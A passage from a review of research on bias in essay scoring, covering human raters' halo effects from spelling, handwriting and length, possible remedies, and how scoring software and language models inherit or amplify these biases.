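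The experiment does not show whether the examiners had a vocabulary halo. Naismith and Juffs estimated the effect on vocabulary scores while holding the other three scores constant. If rarer words also raised the grammar score, this adjustment would remove the shared increase. The examiners' grammar and coherence scores could be used to test for a halo, but the published analysis does not report whether vocabulary affected them.

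A German experiment did test whether complex language affects content grades. Weiss, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2019), in *Computationally Modeling the Impact of Task-Appropriate Language Complexity and Accuracy*, used software to select essays from the Abitur, the German school-leaving exam. Eight had more complex language and eight had less, and all had received middling grades in the real exam. Complexity included sentence structure and connectives as well as vocabulary. The 33 teachers, who had taught for 5 to 38 years, each graded eight of the essays for language, content and overall performance on a scale of 0 to 15. The table gives the estimated change in each grade.

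| Grade | More complex language | One standard deviation more errors |
|---|---|---|
| Language | +1.37 | −1.99 |
| Content | +0.61 | −1.27 |
| Overall | +0.70 | −1.52 |

Complex language raised the language grade, as the grading instructions intended, but did not significantly affect the content grade (*p* = 0.12). Errors lowered all three grades. Weiss and colleagues conclude that teachers can ignore complexity when they grade content, but not errors. They suggest that their results differ from those of Vögelin and colleagues because their teachers were experienced and familiar with the grading task, and because the essays were unaltered.

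The conclusion about complexity is too strong for the data. The estimate of 0.61 has a margin of error of almost 0.8, so the true effect on content grades could be zero or as large as the effect on language grades. That margin is probably too narrow, because the analysis did not account for differences between individual essays or teachers.

The choice of essays could also have hidden a halo effect. If two essays got the same overall grade in the real exam and one had better language, that one probably had slightly weaker content. Teachers who then gave both the same content grade would be overrating the essay with better language. The finding about errors has a related weakness. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that students who make fewer errors may also have better ideas, and they planned to have teachers grade corrected versions of the same essays.

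## Why raters respond to these features, and what reduces the effect

Psychologists and language testers have several explanations for why misspellings lower a score for argument and why neat handwriting raises a score for content. Each concerns a different stage of scoring and suggests a different remedy. The remedies range from a one-sentence warning to typing up every essay, and most have little evidence behind them.

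### The first impression

Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, recorded four experienced raters thinking aloud as they scored the STEP, an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. Each rater scored 24 short texts from 0 to 5 on four scales: task fulfilment, presentation (which includes spelling and punctuation), organization and grammar. The raters read a text through and formed an overall impression, then scored one scale at a time while looking back at the text and the scale descriptions. Sometimes they reviewed all four scores at the end.

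About 89 percent of the comments the raters made while scoring concerned features in the scales, which suggests that the system worked as intended. But a rater can refer to a scale without basing the score on it. One rater read a text that was very short but suited the task. The scales did not mention the quantity of ideas, and the description of a 4 for task fulfilment seemed to fit. She hesitated over that score and then over organization, saying "it doesn't feel like it should be four". She eventually gave 4 on both scales but lowered presentation from 4 to 3 because of "a couple of spelling errors".

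The rater's comments suggest that she took off a point because of the essay's length, although the scores alone would suggest that poor spelling was the reason. Lumley concludes that raters use scale descriptions mainly to justify their decisions, and that a complex first impression strongly influences those decisions. This could produce a halo effect. If misspellings lower a rater's overall impression, and the rater then looks for scores that match that impression, the scores for organization and argument will fall too.

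Lumley's recordings show that this can happen but not how often. Lumley studied only four raters and chose texts whose earlier scores had been surprising, because they were more likely to reveal difficulties. Raters who think aloud can also report only the influences they notice. Russell and Tao's raters scored typed essays lower than handwritten ones, yet none at first reported using different standards.

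### Reading ease mistaken for quality

Reading can feel easy or hard, and psychologists call this feeling processing fluency. Reber and Greifeneder (2017), in *Processing Fluency in Education*, explain how it could affect a grade. Legible handwriting makes an essay easier to read, and that ease is mildly pleasant or suggests that things are going well. The rater feels this while judging the essay and mistakes it for a response to the content.

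Greifeneder, Zelt and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a better understanding of the legibility bias in performance assessments*, ran two experiments with students at a German university. Each participant evaluated several handwritten essays of varying quality. One group saw a given essay in very legible handwriting and the other in less legible handwriting, and the groups switched from one essay to the next. Legible essays got better evaluations in both experiments. The researchers also tested whether readers were guessing the writer's gender from the handwriting and grading accordingly, but this did not explain the result.

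The theory also predicts that people can discount the feeling once they know where it comes from. Greifeneder, Alt and colleagues (2010), in *On writing legibly*, found the same bias in three experiments and showed that readers can control it. According to Reber and Greifeneder, grading became less biased when it was obvious that reading ease might influence how good an essay seemed. They describe a similar result for speech. Listeners found statements less credible when spoken in a foreign accent, even though they believed the speakers were only reading out what an experimenter had given them. Listeners who knew that the accent was hard to understand could correct for it.

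People may rely on how easy a task feels mainly when they have no better basis for judgment. In an experiment that Reber and Greifeneder summarize, students ran on the spot for 15 seconds or two minutes and then compared their performance with the average student's. Those who rarely exercised rated themselves higher after the short run than after the long one, while regular exercisers gave similar ratings after either run. By analogy, raters who know the scoring standard well should be less affected by handwriting. The evidence on essays does not clearly support this, since experienced teachers also penalized poor handwriting in several of the experiments described earlier.

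Reading ease explains the other effects much less well. Russell and Tao's raters all said that typed essays were easier to read, but gave them lower scores. The font that imitated handwriting was the hardest to read and got the highest scores. The IELTS examiners in the previous section gave higher vocabulary scores to essays that contained rare words, even though rare words should make an essay harder to read. Reading ease also doesn't explain why a long essay would score higher than an equally readable short one.

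### Guesses about the writer

Raters also form a picture of the writer. *Can AI solve handwriting bias*, an article by the writing assessment company No More Marking, quotes experienced examiners discussing a handwritten script. One says the writer is "definitely a boy", and another remark is "Scruffy writing, can't be bothered writing too much".

Such guesses could affect scores in several ways. A rater who decides a student is lazy may take marks off as a punishment, as some of Rezaei and Lovorn's raters did when they blamed misspellings on a failure to run a spell check. A rater may also like some writers more than others. In an experiment with 422 participants, Mangas Afonso, Keizer and colleagues (2024) found that people judge handwriting similar to their own as friendlier and more trustworthy. This may be why some of Russell and Tao's raters felt closer to students whose handwriting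 they could see, although the 2024 experiment did not involve grading.

Guessing a writer's ability is more defensible, because essays with fewer misspellings tend to be better in other ways. If raters use such guesses when they are unsure of a score, they should rely on them most when the text is hard to judge. In Chase's handwriting experiment, raters' expectations of the writer affected scores most when the handwriting was poor, which fits this prediction.

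Some deductions may be deliberate, since the teachers in Klein and Taub's study took into account only the features of presentation they considered fair to grade. A warning about unintended bias may not change the scores of a teacher who believes that careless work deserves a lower grade.

### When the rubric does not settle the score

Even raters who want to follow the rubric have to decide what it means. One STEP task asked candidates to describe the house they would like to win in a competition, but two candidates explained why they deserved to win. The task fulfilment scale covered both relevance and clarity, and gave no guidance on how to score a clear but irrelevant text.

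The four raters handled these two texts differently. One gave both the lowest score, 1, for task fulfilment, although she called the first "completely comprehensible" and thought a 1 for the second seemed "rather harsh". Another did not comment on relevance. A third objected only to the second text and gave it a 2 on all four scales, although relevance has nothing to do with spelling or grammar. The trainers had foreseen the problem and given raters notes that encouraged tolerance. The fourth rater consulted these notes but still could not decide. She then apparently relied on length, giving the second text a 3 because she had given a 2 to the first, whose writer "hardly wrote anything at all".

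Raters who have to justify a score also need evidence to cite. Lumley suggests that this is why expert raters spend so much time classifying errors, which are the clearest evidence on the page. A missing linking word such as "however" is also easier to point out than an argument's lack of direction, and the raters commented on such omissions even though the scale for organization did not mention them.

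Clearer wording should help, but Lumley doubts it could remove such conflicts, because any scale has to simplify. Erdosy (2001) quotes an earlier researcher, Vaughan, who found that raters do not "internalize a predetermined grid" and apply it uniformly to every essay. But vague wording cannot fully explain bias. On its own, it would make scores more scattered, with some raters too generous and others too harsh. For long or neat essays to score higher on average, raters must also tend to resolve their doubts in the same direction.

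### Quick and controlled judgment

Jansen and colleagues explain halo effects with the continuum model, which Fiske and Neuberg (1990) developed to describe how people form impressions of one another. It places judgments on a range from quick to controlled. In a quick judgment, a person assigns something to a category and bases the rest of the judgment on that category. A rater might see several misspellings, think of the essay as the work of a weak student, and give it low scores on every criterion. In a controlled judgment, which takes more effort, the rater collects information about each criterion separately and combines it according to a rule.

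The model predicts that a halo shrinks when raters pay close attention to the criterion they are scoring and grows when an essay seems to fit a familiar type. It also implies that time pressure should enlarge the halo, because a hurried rater has less opportunity for controlled judgment. The experiments described so far did not test the effect of time pressure. A researcher could give two groups of raters the same matched versions of an essay, allow one group three minutes and the other ten, and compare how much the errors lower the content score.

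The closest evidence comes from Palermo (2022), *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, which analyzed 644,670 scores that 1,329 professional raters gave to short written answers in American state tests. Raters on the evening shift were slightly less accurate than those on the day shift. Tiredness could explain this, but so could differences in who chooses to work evenings. The comparison also does not show whether the extra mistakes were halo effects.

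### A warning about spelling

In their second experiment, Jansen and colleagues tested whether alerting raters to the problem would reduce the halo. Sixty-six trainee teachers of English scored the same four essays on the same scales as the trainees in the first experiment. Before scoring, 30 read that studies had shown that spelling errors strongly influence teachers' assessments of text quality. The other 36, the control group, read only a request to judge the texts in a balanced and fair way.

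The table shows how much lower the average score was for essays with many errors than for essays with few.

| Scale | Drop in control group | Drop in warned group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic score | 1.04 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 1.60 | 1.52 | 0.08 |
| Support of arguments | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Introduction and conclusion | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Vocabulary | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
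| Overall task completion | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Grammar | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Organization of paragraphs | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

These figures depend on correcting what appears to be a labeling mistake. The control group's published averages do not fit the reported tests. For paragraph organization, for example, they imply that the warning halved the drop, but the test showed practically no effect. Two pairs of columns were probably swapped. Every trainee scored as many strong essays as weak ones, and as many with few errors as with many, so a group's average must be the same whichever way the researchers divide the essays. The published averages meet this condition on every scale only if the columns are switched back, and the corrected averages also fit the tests.

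The warning worked best for support of arguments, where the halo almost disappeared. Warned trainees gave higher scores than the control group to essays with many errors (2.65 against 2.39) and lower scores to essays with few errors (2.72 against 3.00), so the warning reduced both the penalty for misspellings and the reward for clean text. Jansen and colleagues also report significant reductions for vocabulary and task completion, but not for the other three scales where they consider an effect of spelling to be a halo.

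The evidence that the warning worked on some scales but not others is weak. The reductions for vocabulary and task completion are significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for a reduction and ignores the possibility of an increase. The reduction for introductions and conclusions was at least as large, but the scores varied too much for it to be significant.

Jansen and colleagues nevertheless try to explain the pattern with the continuum model. They suggest that trainees had clear ideas about support, vocabulary and task completion, which made controlled judgment possible, but found the other three scales too complex. This conflicts with their explanation of the first experiment, which treated introductions and conclusions as especially easy to judge. The model is difficult to test if the same scale can be considered easy in one experiment and hard in the next to explain the results.

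Comparing the two experiments raises a more serious doubt about the warning. On the six scales where errors should not count, the average drop was 0.61 in the control group and 0.35 in the warned group. In the first experiment, it was 0.33 among trainees who had read no such warning. The warned trainees were no less biased than these earlier trainees, and the warning looks effective only because the control group was unusually biased. The trainees in the two experiments came from different seminars, and random assignment makes the comparison within the second experiment fairer than one between experiments. Still, the control group's halo effect may have been large partly by chance, so the result needs replication with more raters.

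The warning may have had a side effect on the holistic scores. Errors are supposed to lower these scores, but they did so only about half as much in the warned group as in the control group. Raters may have overcorrected, a risk Reber and Greifeneder identify because people rarely know how strongly a bias has affected them. Alternatively, the warning may have removed only an excessive deduction. The experiment does not settle the question, because the warning had no statistically significant effect on the holistic and spelling scores taken together.

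### Telling raters what to ignore

Asking raters to be fair, or to ignore a feature, seems to achieve little. The control group still showed a large halo effect after reading a request for balanced judgment, and the teachers in Marshall's experiments still gave lower grades to essays with errors after he told them to judge only the content. Reber and Greifeneder suggest that explaining how a feature distorts judgment may help more than telling people to ignore it. This would account for the better results with warnings about handwriting and spelling, but none of these experiments compared the two kinds of instruction directly.

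Russell and Tao gave some of their raters a much fuller explanation. All 12 raters in their second study had three hours of standard training, and four then had an extra session on the penalty for typed text. These four reviewed earlier research and compared handwritten and typed copies of the same essays to see how the format changed the apparent length and the visibility of errors. They also scored four essays in both formats and discussed the differences. The trainers advised them to keep a mental count of the errors they noticed and to consider what was influencing them before choosing a score.

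These four raters gave 60 essays an average total of 15.07 out of 20 when handwritten and 15.22 when typed, whereas the other eight scored the typed versions about 1.3 points lower. The extra session appears to have removed the penalty, but four raters is a very small sample, and the experiment cannot show which part of the session made the difference.

Equal scores can also be inaccurate. The extra session worked mainly by raising the scores for typed essays. That is an improvement for topic development, where visible misspellings should not matter. But the typed essays' average score for conventions also rose, from 5.98 to 6.48, about the same as for the handwritten versions. The session made the two formats comparable, which is fair to students who choose between them, but it may have done so by making raters more lenient about errors they could see.

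### Sample essays that break the pattern

A similar approach could reduce the influence of length. Length and score rose together in the SAT samples that Perelman examined, but trainers could include a short essay that deserves a high score and a long, repetitive one that deserves a low score. Kobrin and colleagues showed that some short essays do receive high scores. One of Russell and Tao's raters made a similar suggestion about typed text, saying it would have helped to see sample essays in both formats.

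Training raters on sample essays whose length is unrelated to their score has a good rationale but no direct experimental support. A test would need two groups of raters who learn the same rubric, one from samples like these and the other from samples in which longer essays score higher. If the first group gave less credit to padded versions of an essay, the choice of samples would be at least partly responsible for the effect of length.

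Trainers would also need to check whether the lesson had worked, and ordinary qualifying tests are too short for that. In the program that Palermo studied, raters qualified if they matched the expert score on at least seven of ten answers in one of two sets and never missed by more than a point. Qualifying results predicted later accuracy, unlike experience or education, but a rater could pass despite a consistent error on one kind of text. For example, a rater who scored every short answer one point too low could still pass if the set contained no more than three of them.

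### Separate scales and separate readers

Analytic scoring gives each feature its own scale. This limits the distortion when raters score each scale independently and makes a halo effect easier to detect when they don't, but both experiments by Jansen and colleagues show that it does not prevent one.

One reason may be that the same person scores all the scales after one reading. A program could ask one rater to score only the argument and another only the spelling and grammar. With no spelling score to give, the argument rater might find it easier to ignore errors, or might lower the argument score for them instead. Marshall's raters gave only a content grade and still penalized errors, so separating the tasks is unlikely to be enough.

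Giving the rater who scores content a typed copy with the spelling corrected would be more effective, because that rater would not see the misspellings. Russell and Tao reject correction as a remedy because it changes the student's text. That objection is decisive for a holistic or conventions score, but much weaker when another rater scores the original for conventions. The copy would still show grammar errors and length, and correcting a badly misspelled word may require guessing what the student meant.

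### Typing up every essay

If raters read every essay as typed text, handwriting could not affect scores, and no student would gain or lose by choosing to type. Russell and Tao considered this impractical for large testing programs in 2004, when a person had to type each handwritten essay. Software that reads handwriting has since made it more feasible.

The larger problem is that typing up essays affects students differently depending on how well they spell. A student whose handwriting had hidden many misspellings could lose more points than one who spells well, even in the score for content. Copying can also introduce errors, as it did in the study by Wolfe and colleagues, and software might add mistakes or silently correct some of the student's.

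Printing essays in a font that looks like handwriting, as Russell and Tao tried, has a different drawback, because a testing program would equalize scores by making essays harder to read carefully.

### Word limits

A word limit doesn't change how raters respond to length, but it makes essays differ less in length. In the model from the beginning, the unfair difference between two essays' scores is *w*, the weight that raters give a feature, times the difference in that feature. Suppose raters add 0.36 points for every 100 words, the upper end of the estimates from the TOEFL data. Two equally good essays of 200 and 500 words would then differ by 1.08 points. If the instructions kept all essays between 300 and 400 words, the largest possible difference due to length would be 0.36 points.

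This benefit depends on students reaching the minimum. In a short exam, many weaker writers may not, and the maximum would then shorten only the best essays. A maximum also prevents students from showing they can develop an idea at length, which matters if the rubric rewards development. Word limits therefore suit coursework and longer exams better, where almost everyone has time to write enough.

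### Statistical models of raters

Testing programs can also correct some rater errors after scoring. The STEP used Rasch analysis, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each task is and how harsh each rater is. It then adjusts each candidate's result so that having a harsh rater does not lower it. The method also flags candidates whose scores do not fit the expected pattern, which is how Lumley found texts for the think-aloud study.

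Researchers can use a model to check for halo by comparing the scores that one rater gives on different scales. Suppose most raters give an essay 4 for argument, 2 for spelling and 3 for organization, while one rater gives it 3 for everything. If that rater does the same with essay after essay, the scores probably reflect an overall impression. But some students really are about equally good at everything. Researchers call the resulting similarity true halo, to distinguish it from the illusory halo that raters create. They can use a model to identify a rater whose scores are more uniform than those of colleagues who read the same essays.

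A halo that all raters share is much harder to detect. If every rater takes a fifth of a point off the argument score of a badly spelled essay, no rater stands out. In the model's results, poor spellers would appear to argue slightly less well, which is plausible and may be partly true. Separating the halo from a real difference in argument would require outside information, such as scores for corrected copies of the same essays.

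Russell and Tao also mention adjusting scores to compensate for the typed-text penalty. A testing program could add a fixed amount to every typed essay, but this assumes the penalty is the same for everyone. A bonus based on the American experiments would have made scores less fair in the German sample of Canz and colleagues, where typed copies already scored higher.

### Agreement and validity

Testing programs usually judge their raters by how well they agree. High agreement is necessary for a fair score, because if two raters often disagree about the same essay, a student's result depends on who reads it. But it is not sufficient, because raters who share a bias also agree with each other.

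The model makes this precise. Suppose two raters score many essays whose true quality has a variance of 1, and each rater's random error has a variance of 0.5. A feature outside the rubric, such as neatness, also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to quality. If both raters give it the weight *w*, then:

correlation between the two raters = (1 + *w*²) / (1.5 + *w*²)

correlation between one rater's scores and true quality = 1 / √(1.5 + *w*²)

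With no bias, the two raters' scores correlate 0.67 with each other and 0.82 with true quality. If both raters give neatness a weight of 0.5, their scores correlate more with each other (0.71) but less with true quality (0.76). If training then removes the bias from only one rater, the correlation between the two drops to 0.62, even though that rater's scores have become more accurate. Anyone who checked only agreement would conclude that the training had failed.

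Russell and Tao's first study shows how raters can agree closely and still be biased. When pairs of raters scored eighth-grade essays, their scores were within one point of each other 94 percent of the time for topic development and 99 percent of the time for conventions. Yet typed versions scored about two points lower in total than handwritten ones. Both raters in a pair always read the essay in the same format, so a shared reaction to print could not make them disagree.

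In their second study, raters' total scores matched exactly most often, 55 percent of the time, on essays in the font that imitated handwriting, which some raters had not read carefully. The four raters with extra training matched exactly on 27 percent of handwritten essays and 30 percent of typed ones. With so few raters, chance could explain much of this, and by a looser standard the trained raters agreed at least as well as the others, with totals within one point of each other more than 80 percent of the time. But ranking these conditions by exact agreement would have put the hard-to-read font first and the trained raters last, even though the trained raters showed no typed-text penalty.

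Adding more raters doesn't solve the problem either. No More Marking has teachers compare pairs of texts and decide which is better, and each text is judged 20 times. The company argues that combining so many judgments cancels out errors and biases. It does cancel out random errors and quirks that differ between teachers, but if most teachers prefer neat handwriting, 20 judgments will measure that preference more precisely rather than remove it.

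Raczynski (2014) randomly assigned 66 raters to self-paced or collaborative training and compared their scores for 50 essays with expert scores. This design can show which training brings raters closer to the experts, but it can show which one reduces bias only if the experts don't share that bias. If the experts reward length more than they should, the training that best teaches raters to do the same will look the most successful.

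The conditions that produce agreement could even encourage bias. Lumley describes Charney's (1984) argument that raters have to work quickly and superficially to be consistent, because thoughtful reading brings out their individual reactions. If Charney is right, the continuum model suggests that programs that push raters toward consistency may also push them toward the quick judgments that produce halo effects. Huot (1993) found evidence that careful reading does not necessarily reduce agreement, so programs may be able to have both.

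Programs could test for shared bias directly by adapting a procedure that many already use. In the tests Palermo studied, experts had already scored about 5 percent of the answers given to raters, and the raters could not tell which ones. A program could instead include two versions of the same essay, one neat and one untidy, or one with misspellings and one without, and send them to different raters. Any consistent difference in the content scores would reveal a bias, even if the raters agreed closely with one another.

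## What scoring software learns from human essay scores

Many testing programs now use software to score essays. *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores* (Barkaoui and Woodworth, 2023) reports that the Duolingo English Test relies on automated scores alone, while the TOEFL combines them with human ones. Software doesn't get tired, and handwriting can't affect a program that reads typed text. But a program built to reproduce human scores can learn the raters' habits, and it can even rely on length more than the raters did.

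### Fitting a program to human scores

Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007), in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, describe the usual method of training scoring software. Human raters first score a training set of up to several hundred essays. The program measures features of each essay, such as word count, grammar error rate and average word length. A statistical procedure, most often regression, then finds the feature weights that best predict the human scores. Developers check the weights on a second set of scored essays, and the program then applies them to new essays.

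Ellis Page, who created the first essay-scoring program in 1966, called the features it measured "proxes" because they approximate the qualities that matter. Such a program cannot judge whether an argument is well developed, so it counts features that tend to accompany well-developed arguments.

Regression gives weight to any feature that improves the prediction, whether or not the rubric mentions it. Like the slope in the simple model at the beginning, this weight combines any reward that raters give the feature with any quality that is correlated with it but missed by the program's other features. Even if raters ignored length, the program would reward it as long as better writers wrote more and the program could not detect everything that made their essays better.

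As a result, the program's scores usually follow length more closely than the raters' scores do. If length is one of the features in an ordinary regression, then in the training set:

program's correlation with length = raters' correlation with length / program's correlation with raters

If human scores correlate 0.6 with length and the program's scores correlate 0.8 with the human scores, the program's scores correlate 0.75 with length. The regression keeps all the variation in human scores that length can predict but loses much of the rest, so length accounts for a larger share of the variation in the program's scores.

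### Word counts and early e-rater

ETS has used its own scoring program, e-rater, since 1999. In an early study, *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*, Burstein and Chodorow reported that e-rater agreed with human readers about 92 percent of the time, roughly as often as two human readers agreed with each other.

The same researchers later compared e-rater with a formula that used only an essay's word count and the square of that count (*Beyond Essay Length*, Chodorow and Burstein, 2004). The formula explained 53 percent of the variance in human scores on TOEFL essays, as Fleckenstein and colleagues report. Including the square allows each extra word to add less as an essay gets longer. The 1999 version of e-rater explained little beyond what length could predict. A 2001 version did significantly better and depended less on length, because it relied more on topical content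 and on how complex and varied the vocabulary was.

The 2001 version also reproduced the human readers' pattern of score differences between Spanish, Arabic and Japanese speakers, even when Chodorow and Burstein controlled for length. The groups may have differed in how well they wrote, or the program may have learned a bias from the readers' scores. Its scores would match the readers' equally well in either case.

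In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, Attali and Burstein (2006) acknowledge that a program can agree with human raters almost as well as they agree with each other by considering only essay length. "Clearly, such a system is not valid," they write. They designed the features of the new e-rater to be relatively independent of length. For example, it divides the number of errors by the number of words.

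Length still affected some of these features. To handle error-free essays, the program adds one to each error count before dividing by the number of words, so an error-free essay of 100 words gets the same adjusted error rate as a 400-word essay with three errors. The two features that generally had the most weight were organization, which reflects how many of the expected parts an essay has, and development, which is the average length of those parts. Multiplying the number of parts by their average length gives roughly the length of the essay.

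### Lowering the weight on length

Ben-Simon and Bennett tried replacing the statistical weights with expert judgment. They asked two committees of five writing experts each how much different aspects of writing should count in two essays from a national test of American eighth graders. The committees initially gave length 4 to 11 percent of the total weight and pointed out that it was not explicitly in the rubric. E-rater normally gave length 30 percent, a default its developers had set by hand to keep length from dominating. The experts wanted organization, development and topical content to make up 63 to 71 percent of the score, compared with about 20 percent in e-rater.

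The committees revised their weights after learning how e-rater measured each aspect. The first committee, which had also seen e-rater's weights, gave length a final weight of 19 percent, and the second gave it 2 percent. The table shows how closely each set of scores followed length in essays by 1,005 students.

| Scores | Weight on length | Correlation with length, essay 1 | Correlation with length, essay 2 |
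|---|---|---|---|
| One human rater | – | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| e-rater, usual weights | 30% | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| e-rater, first committee | 19% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| e-rater, second committee | 2% | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The first committee reduced the weight on length by a third, but the scores then followed length more closely. The committee had also given more weight to organization and development, which together largely duplicate length. The second committee almost eliminated length from the formula, but its scores still followed length more closely than the human rater's did.

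Part of the gap exists because a single human rating contains random error, which weakens its correlation with anything else. Correcting for that error, using the correlation between two human ratings, raises the human figures to about 0.65 and 0.71, which are still below every e-rater figure in the table.

The closer link with length didn't make the program's scores a better measure of writing. Some of the students had taken a separate writing test with different essay topics and different raters. Human scores correlated 0.52 and 0.56 with the results of that test, while the correlations for the e-rater versions in the table ranged from 0.44 to 0.53. The experts examined essays on which the program and the human rater strongly disagreed, and found that the program had given higher scores than the human rater to some essays that merely restated the question.

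Barkaoui and Woodworth cite two other studies that found a strong link between automated scores and length. In one, length accounted for about 60 percent of the variance in e-rater scores. In the other, it accounted for 85 percent of the variance in scores from IntelliMetric, a competing program. Length accounted for 39 percent of the variance in human scores on the SAT essay, although the essays were different.

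### Repeating an essay

Newer scoring programs can learn from the text itself instead of a short list of features. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) trained DeBERTa, a relatively small language model, to predict human scores from 1 to 6 on 15,528 school essays. Its scores agreed closely with human scores on new essays (0.87 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers, who work for ETS, then altered the new essays to see whether they could raise the scores.

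| Change to the essay | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Whole essay repeated once | +0.93 |
| Whole essay repeated twice | +1.28 |
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays added | −0.09 |
| Pretentious, irrelevant paragraph added | −0.05 |
| Paragraphs put in random order | −0.06 |
| Words put in random order | −2.10 |

The program scored nearly 80 percent of essays at least a point higher when their text was repeated once. Impressive words did not easily inflate its scores, but it hardly penalized essays whose paragraphs were out of order.

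The program probably rewarded repetition because its training set contained few essays with repeated text, so it did not learn from the human scores to treat repeated text differently from new text. In ordinary essays, more words usually mean more content, and the program applied that pattern where it no longer held. The human raters probably did not reward repetition themselves, since a rater who noticed the same essay twice would have little reason to add a point. A program can therefore have a stronger bias than the raters it learned from, and comparing its scores with theirs on ordinary essays will not reveal it.

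### Asking a language model to apply a rubric

A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model to score an essay using the rubric, without training it on any scored essays. The model then can't learn the habits of that test's raters. It may still have learned from its training text to associate certain features with good writing, or learned from people's preferences between answers to favor longer ones.

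*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested this approach on three collections of essays that human raters had already scored. The models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which anyone can download. The table compares the human scores with those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, whose scores agreed best with the raters'.

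| Collection | Essays | Human correlation with length | Llama correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0: US students, holistic score | 24,728 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS: learners of English, three analytic scores | 8,487 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE: learners of English, six analytic scores | 6,482 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The model's lower correlation with length on ASAP 2.0 is weak evidence that it gives length less weight than human raters do. Kucia and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the model avoids the human tendency to confuse length with quality, but its scores could also follow length less closely because they are less accurate. At best, they correlated with the human scores at about 0.6. The human scores correlated with length at 0.71. If a program copied the human scores and added enough random error to lower its correlation with them to 0.6, its scores would correlate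 with length at about 0.6 × 0.71, or 0.43, slightly less than the model's did.

Random error in the model's scores can't explain the ELLIPSE result, because it would have made their correlation with length lower than that of the human scores. On those essays, the model responded to length, or to something that goes along with it, more than the raters did. Scores from a program fitted to the human scores would probably have correlated very strongly with length on ASAP 2.0 and much less on ELLIPSE, as the raters' scores did. The model's correlations varied much less between collections.

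The model was also stricter than the raters about errors. When Kucia and colleagues gave it only the names of the ELLIPSE criteria, its scores on the 1-to-5 scale averaged about a point below the raters' for grammar and for conventions, but only 0.12 points below for cohesion. Adding the full rubric improved its agreement with raters on ASAP 2.0 but reduced it on ELLIPSE, so a model given a rubric does not necessarily apply it as the raters do. More capable models may follow a rubric better, but Kucia and colleagues did not test proprietary models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

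### A test where writing skill should not count

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, studied a program that scores a test of personal and professional skills, such as collaboration. Students read or watch a scenario, such as two friends clashing over a group project, and write a short answer about how to handle it. Spelling, vocabulary and sentence structure are not supposed to count. Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, which runs the test and so has an interest in showing that the program works.

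The program combines the two approaches. GPT-5 models first check whether an answer has particular features, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict. A regression fitted to human ratings then determines how much each feature counts toward a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers, which averaged 54 words and a score of 3.11, and had the program score them again.

| Change to the answer | Average words | Average score | *d* |
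|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Sentence restating the scenario | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock sentence promising a respectful approach | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Repeating the answer lowered its score by 0.29 points, whereas repeating an essay had raised the score DeBERTa gave it by 0.93 points on a scale of 1 to 6. The contrast is encouraging, but the two programs scored different kinds of text for different qualities. A fairer comparison would have both kinds of program score the same repeated essays.

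The stock sentence is harder to call filler, because a respectful approach is relevant to many of the scenarios. Scores became less spread out when Walsh and Ivan added it, which suggests that weaker answers gained the most. A student could memorize such a sentence before the test, as they could the shell language in argumentative essays.

Randomly changing characters had little effect on scores until the changes became extreme. With 30 percent of characters altered, the average score was still 2.98 (*d* = −0.11), although a person would struggle to read the answer. The average fell to 2.24 at 40 percent and 1.70 at 50 percent. This is good evidence that the program can decipher damaged text, but it is a limited test of a spelling halo. Random letters don't look like a weak or careless student's mistakes, so they may not trigger the same associations as ordinary misspellings.

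Walsh and Ivan had GPT-5 mini rewrite the answers in simpler or more complex language while keeping their meaning, then measured the reading level with a formula based on word and sentence length. Versions about six school grades apart got similar scores, with a *d* of around 0.1. Over the full range, from a third-grade level to a first-year college level, the average score rose from 2.89 to 3.22, a larger difference than the drop from repeating an answer. The simplest versions were also about seven words shorter than the most complex ones, so the rewriting may have removed some content.

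### When the model ignores the instruction

Language models can also penalize style after being told not to. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 20 essay questions and made three altered versions of each answer. They asked Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to score the content from 1 to 10 and told them not to penalize grammar, spelling, style or informal language. The table shows the average drop in score for each change.

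| Change | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, spelling and punctuation errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Phrasing typical of non-native speakers | 1.35 | 0.90 |

The same kinds of changes had little effect on answers to math and programming questions. The essay result resembles Marshall's experiments, in which teachers penalized errors after being told to judge only the content, but nobody had fitted these models to a set of essay scores. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that the models learned to associate informal language with poor content from their training text, where much of the best material is formal. Rewriting an argument in slang can also make it less precise, so part of the larger penalties may be fair. No human raters scored the altered versions to check whether the arguments had become weaker.

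The models in this experiment were less capable than those Walsh and Ivan used, which may explain why the results differ. The kind of question could also matter. Jadhav and colleagues asked for one score for the whole answer, which leaves room for a general impression, whereas Walsh and Ivan's program used questions about specific features. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. When a model scored several criteria in one request, the scores reflected a shared general impression, much like the halo effect in human raters. Asking about each criterion in a separate request halved this effect.

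### Whose habits a program inherits

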